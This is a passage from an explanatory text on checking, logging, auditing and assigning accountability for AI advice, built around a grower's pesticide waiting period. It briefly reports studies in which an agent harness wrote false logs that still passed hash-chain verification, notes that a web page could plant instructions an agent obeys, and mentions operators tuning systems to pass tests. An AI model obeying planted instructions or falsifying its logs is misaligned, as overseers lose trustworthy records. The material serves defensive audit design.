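Highlighting takes up less space than a map of claims, but Warren and colleagues describe two experiments in which it had different results. Hyo Jin Do and co-workers coloured parts of an answer according to how factual they were, and users found the answer easier to validate and trusted it more. Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson highlighted the parts the model was uncertain about, which reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, Bo's team found that marking uncertain words, or withholding the direct answer, often took users more time without reliably improving their judgement of when to rely on the system. A plain disclaimer that stayed on the screen could be effective.

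Another remedy is to have users decide before they see the advice. Fok and Weld note that an explanation can anchor a user's view if it arrives before she has formed her own. They describe deliberate obstacles like this as "cognitive forcing", and mention a related design in which the system presents evidence for and against several options without recommending any. These designs make people think harder, but they take more time and effort and leave users less satisfied.

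Deciding first also helps the user see which cases need checking. Suppose the grower can tell whether brown patches are blight 70% of the time and the system 80%, and that their mistakes are independent. They will agree in 62% of cases (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), and when they agree they will be right 90% of the time (0.56 / 0.62). When they disagree, the system will be right only 63% of the time (0.24 / 0.38). She could act at once when they agree and send a photograph to an agronomist when they disagree. If she reads the system's diagnosis first, she may talk herself into agreeing with it, and their agreement would then add very little evidence that the diagnosis is right.

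Asking her to answer first makes sense for a diagnosis, where she has knowledge of her own, but asking her to guess the dose before showing her the label would waste her time.

### When a check is worth its cost

All these displays try to make errors easier to catch or checks cheaper to carry out. Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on how likely an error is and how much harm it would do:

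value of a check = chance of error × chance the check catches it × loss avoided

The check pays if this is more than it costs. Suppose the system gets the waiting period wrong 5% of the time, reading the label catches 90% of such errors, and selling tomatoes with too much residue would cost the grower $400. The check is then worth

0.05 × 0.9 × $400 = $18

If reading the label takes $5 worth of her time, she should do it. It would not be worth her time if the error rate were below about 1.4% (5 / 360), or if the check caught only one error in five, which would reduce its value to $4. She might miss that many errors if she read the label's language poorly.

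She can use the same formula to decide when to stop checking. Advice that passes the first check has only about a 0.5% chance of being wrong. A second check of the same quality would be worth about $1.90 but cost $5, so she would do better to spend the time on the diagnosis, which no one has checked yet.

Low click rates look more reasonable under this rule. A wrong answer about Brazil had no consequences for the participants, so they had no reason to open a source. Their behavior does not show that growers never read labels. But people can apply the rule only if they have some idea of how likely an error is, and the participants who rated wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy evidently did not.

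Whether passages or explanations save the grower more also depends on the cost of false alarms. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people with passages caught about 81% of wrong answers but rejected 16% of right ones, while people with explanations caught about 40% and rejected 2%. Suppose that the grower's system is still wrong 5% of the time and that these rates apply to her, although people probably catch fewer errors when errors are rare. Before counting false alarms, passages would save her about $16 per recommendation and explanations about $8. If rejecting good advice leads to a $10 call to an agronomist, false alarms reduce the savings from passages by only about $1.50, and passages remain the better choice. If it makes her miss the last dry day for spraying, a $100 loss, false alarms reduce the savings by about $15 with passages and $2 with explanations. Explanations would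 then save her more, about $6 per recommendation compared with $1.

The rule includes only the losses of the person who does the checking. A wholesaler who buys the tomatoes also loses money if the waiting period was wrong, and the grower may not take that into account unless someone holds her responsible. The system's operators have more reason to check than any one user does. If 500 growers receive the same waiting period from the same entry in the system's records, checking that entry is worth up to 500 × $18 = $9,000 to the growers combined. Paying an expert $200 to confirm the number would be cheap for the operators, though no single grower would do it.

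## Keeping records and auditing advice

Suppose that a batch of the grower's tomatoes fails a residue test in July, and the dispute with her wholesaler reaches the system's operators in January. She remembers advice to wait 3 days before picking, while the operators believe the system told her 7. An audit log can settle the matter if it holds enough to reconstruct the recommendation. An invented log might hold these entries:

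| Stored item | Entry for the tomato recommendation |
|---|---|
| Question | Her exact words and her photograph of the leaves, 14 July, 08:10 |
| Field data | Tomatoes outdoors, picking planned for 24 July |
| Versions | Language model and its settings, version 12 of the operators' instructions, search index of 1 July |
| Passages | Tomato row of the 2026 label; late blight page of the disease guide |
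| Tool results | Forecast fetched at 08:11: dry until evening |
| Checks | Picking date compared with waiting period: passed |
| Answer as shown | "Spray today at 2 g per litre and wait 7 days", with a link to the label |
| Human change | An agronomist deleted a sentence about a second product at 08:20 |

The operators have to keep the full documents, not only their names, as well as the answer as it appeared on the user's screen. If her phone cut the message off after "2 g per litre", she never saw the waiting period that the system had included.

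*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* adds records of the organisation's decisions, such as who approved a model version and who authorised an urgent fix. In one of its invented cases, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. Investigators would need to know which version the customer used and who approved it, but many organisations have this information scattered across configuration files, software tools and emails. Another case, about a program that drafts doctors' notes, shows why the log should include doctors' edits. If doctors accept nearly every draft unchanged, their review may be a formality.

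### Why running the system again is not enough

The operators could instead enter the July question again. By January, however, they may have changed the instructions and loaded a new label, and the model's supplier may have withdrawn the old version. The weather service would also return a winter forecast.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers even when every input has been saved. Suppose the system's advice is to wait 3 days in one run out of 50, and 7 days in the rest. If the grower received the 3-day answer in July, a rerun would still have a 98% chance of producing the 7-day answer. Rerunning the question would show the operators how the system tends to answer, without establishing which answer she received.

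### The record as a graph

A log lists events chronologically, which makes it hard to see which document was used for which answer. PROV, the W3C standard for describing provenance, arranges the same information as a graph. *The PROV Data Model*, in the prov documentation, defines the graph's three kinds of node. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document. An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for what happened, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

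"The label" makes a poor entity because its contents change, while "the 2026 edition of the label" makes a good one. For the tomato recommendation, the graph would include these links:

- the tomato row *was derived from* the 2026 label
- the writing step *used* the question, the tomato row and the forecast
- the draft answer *was generated by* the writing step
- the writing step *was associated with* the language model
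- the answer as shown *was derived from* the draft, through an edit *associated with* the agronomist

An investigator can follow the links in the graph backwards from the answer to the label. If the operators discover a scanning error in the label, they can follow the links forwards to every answer that used it and warn the growers who received those answers.

PROV's "used" means only that a step took something in. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record the work of AI agents, therefore adds stricter relations. A step *depends on* a passage if the step would have gone differently without that passage, so a step may use ten passages but depend on only one. Establishing dependence requires rerunning the step with the passage removed or altered, which is the one good reason to rerun an old case. More detailed logging can't establish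 it. Wang and colleagues recommend recording each step and putting the remaining resources into the ability to replay it, rather than logging every word the model produces.

Wang and colleagues also add *support*, which has no counterpart in PROV because it requires comparing what two texts say. A person or a program has to make that judgement, and is prone to the same errors as tests of citations. The graph should mark these links as judgements so that readers don't mistake them for logged events. They treat a link based only on the model's own citation as the weakest kind.

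### Protecting the log from later changes

An operator facing a claim for damages might be tempted to change a 3 to a 7 in the log. A *hash* makes this harder. It is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a piece of data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the fingerprint. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, links the entries in a chain:

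hashᵢ = H(hashᵢ₋₁, i, entryᵢ)

Here H is the function that calculates each entry's hash, and i is the entry's number. If someone alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one that went into entry 41. A program can recalculate the chain from the start and report the first break.

Someone who controls the whole log can alter an entry and recalculate every later hash. Regularly sending the latest hash to an outsider, such as a timestamping service, makes this detectable, because a rewritten chain won't match the outsider's copy. A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved an entry, but an operator who holds the key can also sign a false one. As *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out, users still have to trust an operator who runs the protected log alone.

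None of this shows that the original entry was true. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on agents that write software. The program that runs such an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools and usually also writes the log. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain and made it write false logs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

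Logs can also be incomplete without bad intent. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool request at a time. If the model sends several, SWE-agent rejects them and records neither the requests nor the rejection. This or a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, though the logs looked complete.

Careful reading is a poor way to detect altered logs. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 logs and mixed the altered copies with the originals. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals. One language model flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also flagged 42% of the originals.

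A second record, kept by a separate program that the harness could not control, worked much better. It covered the messages to and from the model and the processes that ran. Comparing it with the harness's log exposed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. The researchers had fixed the rules for comparison before those runs. All the tasks were short programming jobs, so the figures may not apply to farm advice.

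Two records can also share a mistake. If a faulty weather station wrongly reports a dry week, the system and the independent record will both contain the error. Someone would have to compare the reading with another station's to find it.

### Making a claim that records can settle

The operators might advertise that "an agronomist approves every spraying recommendation". Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check such a claim until it specifies a policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding whether the claim holds. The operators could instead tell the growers, "In July, a signed-in agronomist approved the exact dose and waiting period in every spraying recommendation before the system sent it." The evidence would be an approval log that the advisory system can't edit and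 the telephone company's record of delivered messages.

If the approval log is complete, one delivered recommendation without an approval contradicts the claim that every delivered recommendation was approved. To support the claim, the auditor has to match every delivered recommendation to an approval. If the approval log for one afternoon is lost and no other evidence contradicts the claim, the correct verdict is "undecidable". Zhao would report the lost log as a separate fault, but not as proof that nobody approved the advice.

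The independent record matters even if the operators' log has valid signatures. If the log lists 300 messages but the telephone company delivered 304, the log is missing four. Zhao works through a similar invented case about emails but has not tested the method on real audits.

Standards for logging are still in draft. The international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, covers what AI systems should be able to log and how to structure the logs, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. It had reached its final draft by late August 2026. The European draft EN 18229-1, which refers to it, was awaiting approval in late September. The European draft's topics, as listed by the German engineering association VDE, include how to choose which events to log and which of them the organisation using the system should monitor. A separate internet draft on the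 identity of AI agents requires tamper-evident logs, but Zhao notes that its minimum fields omit details such as a message's recipient. A log with only those fields would show that the system sent a recommendation, but not to whom.

### Tools, memory and several agents

The tomato recommendation relied on one search and one forecast. An *agent* in the newer sense, a language model that chooses its own steps and tools, may take dozens of steps. Wang and colleagues describe how each addition complicates the record.

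When an agent uses tools, its log has to show where the inputs came from. If the agent requests a forecast for the wrong village, an ordinary log contains the village's name, but not whether the agent took it from the grower's message, an old conversation or a web page. Someone could also plant an instruction in a web page, and the agent might obey it when it next sends a message.

When an agent has memory, a mistake can come from something it stored months earlier. The agent may have summarized a longer conversation last year as "grows under glass", and the grower may since have moved her tomatoes outdoors. To trace this year's mistake, an auditor needs the conversation behind the summary, the date, any later correction, and every answer that used the summary. Wang and colleagues found that the memory systems they reviewed record at least some of what goes in and comes out, but that none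 fully handled conflicts between an old memory and newer evidence.

When several agents cooperate, one might diagnose a crop disease, another choose a product to spray and a third write the answer. One of them may shorten "possibly late blight" to "late blight". The messages between them show which agent dropped "possibly", but blaming that agent for the spraying assumes that the others would have advised differently if it had kept the word, which only a replay with the word restored can test.

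Researchers have few ways to measure how well systems record all this. Wang and colleagues catalogued 25 benchmark entries and found none that covers the whole chain, from evidence and tool results through memory and intermediate claims to the final answer, its effects and any repair. Citation benchmarks have labelled evidence but no tools or memory, while security benchmarks have tool calls and attacks but no labels linking each claim to its evidence. Filling the gap would take runs that others can replay and labelled links between steps, so adding more tests of the same sort wouldn't be enough.

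The catalogue contains 71 works found by following citations from 15 starting points, so it may miss a suitable benchmark. The people who compiled it also rated the benchmarks, without an independent second rater.

### Audits and the access they need

Auditors can use a log of one recommendation to explain that recommendation, but not to determine how often the system is wrong or whether its operators run it responsibly. Those two questions require different audits, and each audit requires different access.

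| Audit | In the tomato system | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Case review | Reconstruct the July recommendation | Its full log, the stored documents and the people involved |
| Fixed question set | Ask 500 questions with known answers | The version that growers use, and reference answers |
| Paired questions | Change one fact and compare the answers | The version that growers use, with enough runs to repeat questions |
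| Organisational audit | Examine who updates labels and who acts on complaints | Internal documents, approval records and staff |

A case review usually begins with a complaint. It can uncover a fault that affects thousands of growers, but reviewers can't calculate an error rate from complaints, because most growers who pick too early never find out.

A fixed question set gives an accuracy rate, but the overall figure can mislead. If 350 of the 500 questions concern products with a 7-day wait, a program that always answers "7 days" scores 70%. Zhao reports a real case in which rules for spotting AI agents with more permissions than they need scored 0.65 out of 1 overall, on a measure that falls with both misses and false alarms. The rules' scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.96 across data sources, and flagging every agent scored 0.60 overall. Auditors should therefore report results by group and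 compare them with a trivial method. They should also keep some questions secret, because operators could otherwise tune the system to pass.

Paired questions test whether the system responds to the right facts. The advice should change if the grower's picking date moves from ten days away to five, but not if only her spelling changes. The auditor also has to repeat identical questions, as in the BlightStop test, to see how often the advice changes by chance.

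Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out an influential method for organisational audits in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). A company's own auditors define the scope, map the system and the people involved, collect documents, test the system, then reflect on the risks before launch. Mapping the tomato system might reveal that nobody has the job of removing expired labels, which no set of test questions would show directly.

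Jakob Mökander and colleagues (2024) separate audits of a company's governance, of the model, and of the application built on it. This separation suits the tomato system because its operators probably rent a model from another company and can't inspect how it was made. Stephen Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that a rigorous audit requires more than questioning a system from outside. *Audit Trails* proposes that companies log approvals and exceptions as they happen, so that an auditor doesn't have to reconstruct them from memory.

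### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose an auditor draws 300 of last season's answers at random, has experts check them, and finds no serious errors. The true rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result doesn't rule out at the usual 95% level:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 0.0099, or about 1%

If a sample contains no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 divided by the sample size, or 1% for the original sample of 300 answers. If the system gives 50,000 answers a season, a rate of 1% means 500 serious errors. That may be tolerable for advice on spacing plants, but not for advice that could put unsafe food on sale. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 answers without a serious error. At ten minutes per answer, experts would need 5,000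 hours to check them, compared with 50 for the original sample.

The calculation assumes that the experts catch every error. If they catch four out of five, the limit rises to about 1.2%. The calculation also covers only logged answers, so if a fault stopped the system from recording its worst answers, the sample would miss them.

Rare groups are a bigger gap in the audit. If 2% of growers have greenhouses, the sample will include about six of them. Six correct answers are compatible with an error rate of up to 39% for that group. The auditor can sample answers to greenhouse growers separately, but only if the log records who has a greenhouse. If the log doesn't identify a group, the overall average will hide that group's error rate.

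### What records and audits cost

Storage is probably the smallest cost. If each question includes a 3 MB photograph, 50,000 answers take up 150 GB, and the operators need only one copy of each label. An independent record requires more storage. In one set of runs by Dai and colleagues, it had to be about as large as the logs it checked, but it took up 2.8 times as much space because some harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step.

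Privacy is a harder problem because the log contains the grower's location, her photographs and perhaps details of her finances. She may ask the operators to delete these, but removing an entry would break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting personal content and calculating each hash from a fingerprint of that content, so the operators can erase the content and still verify the chain. Nobody can reconstruct her recommendation once the content is erased, so the operators have to keep it for as long as disputes are likely and explain that period to her.

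The operators may also regard their instructions and model settings as trade secrets. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) encrypts entries by default and lets the operator disclose them one at a time. This protects secrets, but the operator can withhold damaging entries. It would be safer for the auditor to choose the entries and examine them under a confidentiality agreement.

An independent auditor also costs money. If the operators choose and pay the auditor, an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. A growers' association or regulator could appoint the auditor instead and collect the fee from the operators. If the operators hire their own auditor, outsiders can still ask who drew the sample and whether the auditor defined a serious error before seeing the answers.

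## Who answers for a decision made on AI advice

An audit log can show that the system told the grower to wait 3 days when the current label required 7, but not who should pay for the rejected tomatoes. That is a question of *accountability*, which the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines as a relationship in which one side has to explain and justify its conduct to another. The other side can ask questions and pass judgement, and the first may face consequences.

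By this definition an advisory system can't be accountable, however good its reasons are. If the wholesaler asks why it recommended 3 days, it will produce an answer, but a fine or a lost contract has no effect on it. A person or organisation has to answer for what it recommends.

### Five parties and their records

At least five parties could have caused the early picking.

| Party | Possible fault | Record that would settle it |
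|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer that publishes the label | Printed 3 days by mistake | Dated editions of the label and the regulator's approval |
| Developer of the language model | The model misread a correct label | The stored passage beside the answer, and repeated runs of the same version |
| Service that runs the system | Left last year's label in the collection | Date the new label came out and date the service loaded it |
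| Agronomist who reviews the advice | Approved 3 days without checking, or deleted a correct 7 | Text before and after review, with the time of approval |
| Grower | Read "7 days" and picked after 3 | The answer as shown on her phone, and her spraying and delivery records |

Several of them may share the fault. Suppose the new label came out in March, the service still hadn't loaded it in July, and the agronomist approved the old figure. The grower would have waited 7 days if either the service or the agronomist had been more careful, so each can blame the other. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this "the problem of many hands", one of her four barriers to accountability in computing, which Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones*. The other three are bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

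The records show what each party did, but not what each should have done. If the service's contract promises to load new labels within two weeks, a delay of four months is a clear breach. If nobody agreed on a deadline, the same delay is much weaker evidence that the service was at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish uses *moral crumple zone* for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

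One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, so the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose and the aircraft stalled. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, but by then the nose was so high that the computer treated the readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose far enough for the readings to become valid, the warning started again.

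American news reports focused on the pilots. The official French investigation had also named the system's feedback and the crew's training as causes, and Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors. The pilots did make a serious mistake, but Elish argues that the design made it likely, because two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring an automated aircraft and then had to take over in an emergency, which people do badly. American aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft.

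Some failures produce no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses while its display showed technicians that it had delivered no dose. The press attributed these accidents to the computer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the fault, and that investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer when the story became public. She expects moral crumple zones mainly soon after a highly publicised accident. She writes about public blame and leaves legal liability to others.

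A person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure may deserve some of it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its software had misclassified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking, but the safety driver was looking down. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

In the tomato case, the agronomist is the most likely candidate. If the service advertises that an agronomist approves every recommendation, and gives her 400 to approve in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each, too little to compare a label, a forecast and a photograph. When a wrong waiting period gets through, the log will contain her approval. A fair investigator would also use the log to count her approvals in that hour.

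### When reasons make the user responsible

A service that has shown its reasons and sources can sometimes rightly argue that a user who follows its advice has made the decision her own. This holds only if she had time to examine the reasons, the competence to judge them, access to the evidence, and the freedom to refuse.

These conditions failed in the accidents Elish studied. Flight 447 hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after its sensors froze. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps they should have left running, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level.

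People can also lose the freedom to refuse in less visible ways. A supermarket might buy only from growers who follow the system's plan. An employer might require staff to write a justification whenever they depart from the system's advice, but not when they follow it. In both cases the person formally decides, but refusing the advice is harder than accepting it.

The four conditions can hold for one part of a recommendation and fail for another. The grower can read the waiting period on the packet in a minute, so if she never looks, she bears some responsibility for picking early. But she may not be able to tell late blight from another disease, and she has no access to the weather data behind the 20% forecast. A tick box to "accept responsibility for this recommendation" would not distinguish between the waiting period, the diagnosis and the forecast.

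Her failure to check the packet doesn't excuse the service either. The service could have protected every grower by correcting one entry, which seems a good reason to hold it mainly responsible for the label.

### Whether accountability makes people check

Holding people responsible would be more useful if it also made them more careful. People who aren't held responsible can be very uncritical of automated advice. In *Automation*, a study for NASA, Skitka reports an experiment in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated aid that told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the aid sometimes failed but that their gauges were always right. Six times, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and only one student followed none.

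The students with the aid underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that its instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They also missed more events when the aid failed to report one (2.44 out of six, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid). But they did better over all 100 events, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7, so removing the aid would have caused more errors than it prevented.

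Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of both kinds. A later paper, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, reports an experiment in which 52 students used an aid to tell friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students who had been told they were accountable.

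*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots in a flight simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation did check it more and make fewer errors. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers made it after the experiment and careful pilots may be more likely to describe themselves as accountable. Pilots may have responded differently from students because they answer for their flying every day, so an experimenter's instruction would add little.

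The evidence is limited. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automation, and these experiments used aids that gave brief instructions or identifications, not persuasive written advice. In Skitka's task, anyone who looked at the gauges could catch the mistake. An agronomist with 72 seconds and no copy of the label has no equivalent way to check the advice, and threatening her with consequences won't give her one.

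The effect of accountability probably also depends on what people have to answer for. If the service judges the agronomist by how many recommendations she approves per hour, accountability will make her work faster. To encourage checking, the service could insert a few recommendations with known errors each week and review how many she catches.

### Whether people are owed an explanation or a justification

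Accountability requires reasons, but it leaves open which kind. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, argue that people affected by automated decisions have a claim to a justification and not to an explanation of how the system works. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People need to know whether a decision about them is acceptable, so that they can accept or contest it.
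2. Whether it is acceptable depends on the reasons that count for and against it, not on what caused the decision-maker to choose it.
3. An account of how a system reached its output describes, at best, what caused the output.
4. The account people are owed is therefore a justification.

For the second premise, Babic and colleagues draw a comparison with appeal courts. An American appeal judge reviewing a trial judge's decision examines whether the stated reasons are sound and doesn't try to discover what really moved the trial judge. The same outcome can have several good legal justifications, and the trial judge may not know her own motives.

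The words "at best" in the third premise refer to methods such as LIME, which explains a single case with a linear model. The linear model approximates the AI system only near that case, so the factors given to one loan applicant may not hold for the next.

Babic and colleagues also share Alex John London's view that people can reasonably trust something without understanding it, as they do with many drugs. Understanding doesn't guarantee trust either. For example, a simple, transparent system for allocating donated organs might use all the right factors but also lower a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car, and anyone who understood this would trust the system less.

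A stronger version of the argument is that justification makes transparency unnecessary, partly because accurate models often rely on proxies. A blight model might raise its estimate because of the farm's postcode, if the disease is common in that valley. Knowing this would do little to help the grower decide whether to spray, and she could lose her crop if she rejected the advice because a postcode sounded like a silly reason. It would help her more to hear that her neighbours have blight and her leaves are wet, even if the model never used those facts.

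The sports car example can also serve as an objection. People discover the unfair penalty only because the system is transparent. A patient who had lost his place because of his car would see nothing wrong with a justification that listed need, likely benefit and waiting time.

A pattern of decisions can also be unfair. Suppose a service with too few agronomists receives requests from two growers, each with 2.5 hectares. It tells one to wait for a visit because farms under 3 hectares must wait, but visits the other at once because only farms under 2 hectares must wait. Either limit is defensible, so neither justification looks wrong on its own. Defenders of the stronger argument reply that an auditor can find the inconsistency by comparing justifications across cases, without examining the model's internals. This is a good reply if the records contain enough similar cases, but it makes the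 argument depend on audit logs.

Babic and colleagues allow one exception to the appeal court analogy, when there is evidence that the trial judge took a bribe. The sponsored fungicide is a close parallel, since a justification for choosing BlightStop could be entirely true and still omit that the manufacturer paid for the recommendation.

Babic and colleagues think that justifications should generally not be automated, because facts about the world can't determine which ethical principle should take priority. If a second language model wrote a justification for every recommendation, justifying a bad one might require an error that an expert could spot. This safeguard seems weak for ordinary users, because people who saw a model's explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues accepted about 60% of wrong answers.

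For a single decision, their case for putting justification first is strong. But it doesn't establish that a justification is enough, since people can give good reasons for a decision even when it was improperly influenced or treats similar cases differently.

Babic and colleagues think people have a strong claim to a justification when a system allocates something scarce, such as medical care, but would not require one for each trade by an automated trading program. For cases in between, they suggest providing one on request. Having to justify a decision exposes it to criticism, makes the people responsible stop and think, and shows respect to whoever loses out. They also warn that organisations may use justifications merely to placate people.

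### What EU and UK law requires

For some decisions, EU law requires an account of what the system actually did, not just a justification. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

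A mobile phone company refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. The firm that made the assessment, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, cited trade secrets and told her little except that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was good.

The CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is sufficient. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, might be enough. The right to an explanation is meant to let her give her view and contest the decision.

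If a company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally refused access in such cases was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

This right covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can't always avoid it by having a person give final approval. The CJEU ruled in 2023 that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

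The EU's AI Act (2024) adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that select job applicants. Developers must build these systems to record events automatically, and must give the organisations that use them, which the Act calls deployers, instructions covering accuracy, limitations and how to interpret the output. The design must let a human overseer understand those limitations, guard against overreliance and override the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements resemble the conditions for holding a user responsible, although the Act covers the overseer's need for enough time only under the general word "support".

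Most of this is not yet binding. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the listed high-risk systems, if the person affected believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, it applies even when a human genuinely makes the decision.

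Much ordinary advice falls outside both rights. The table assumes that the high-risk rules already apply.

| Situation | GDPR right to an explanation | AI Act right to an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grower gets advice on spraying her own tomatoes | No | No |
| Customer asks a shop's chatbot about refunds | No | No |
| Manager weighs a hiring score against interviews and rejects an applicant | Probably not | Yes |
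| Company rejects applicants almost entirely on a hiring score | Probably | Yes |

The grower is not covered because nobody else is making a decision about her. She can still use the GDPR to get a copy of the personal data the service holds about her and to have it corrected, for example if it lists her greenhouse as an open field. Neither right obliges the service to tell her why it recommended spraying.

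The UK's ICO recommends more than the minimum. Its guidance advises organisations to consider explaining what a system recommended and how that informed the human decision. It describes six types of explanation:

- *rationale*: why the system produced this result
- *responsibility*: who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- *data*: which data the decision used, and how
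- *fairness*: what the organisation did to prevent bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- *safety and performance*: what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure
- *impact*: how it considered and monitors the effects on people and society

Each type of explanation on the list can describe how the system is designed and run or the outcome in one case, though responsibility is almost entirely about process. The tomato service could adopt the list voluntarily. Its performance explanation might give the share of waiting periods that were wrong in its last audit, which would help growers decide whether to read the packet. The ICO notes that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has changed UK data protection law, so organisations should check the guidance against the current rules.

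### Liability for a chatbot's advice

A service may have to compensate its users even if it doesn't have to explain its advice to them. The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and it refused to refund the difference.

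Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

The chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy, so Moffatt could have checked the answer. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to compare one part of the airline's website with another. By the same reasoning, a service that told the grower to wait 3 days could not escape liability just by linking to a label that required 7.

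The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a company's statements about its own fares. A service that repeats another company's label might argue that it promised only to pass the information on. The outcome could then depend heavily on the service's terms of use and on whether it charges for advice or claims expertise.

A later American ruling shows that warnings can help a developer. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over ChatGPT's false claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won partly because it had warned users about errors and the journalist who received the claim had not believed it. In defamation, it matters whether a reader would take the statement as fact. But a grower who loses a harvest would be suing because she did believe the advice, and she couldn't have known from a general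 warning about AI mistakes that the waiting period was wrong.

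## Agricultural advice

In the mid-1980s, researchers at the US Department of Agriculture built COMAX, which advised cotton growers on irrigation, nitrogen and preparing the crop for harvest. It combined if-then rules with GOSSYM, a program that simulated a cotton field day by day from its soil, weather and what the grower had done so far. COMAX used its rules to set up the simulation, find the day when the plants would run short of water or nitrogen, and adjust the plan. Advice to irrigate on a certain date therefore came with a reason specific to that field.

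Agri-SAGE, the maize planner, works in much the same way but uses a language model in place of the rules. Most current services for farmers combine a language model with a collection of documents and answer by phone. They cover far more crops, but the reason behind an answer is often a passage from a manual written for a whole region.

### Why farm advice is hard to check

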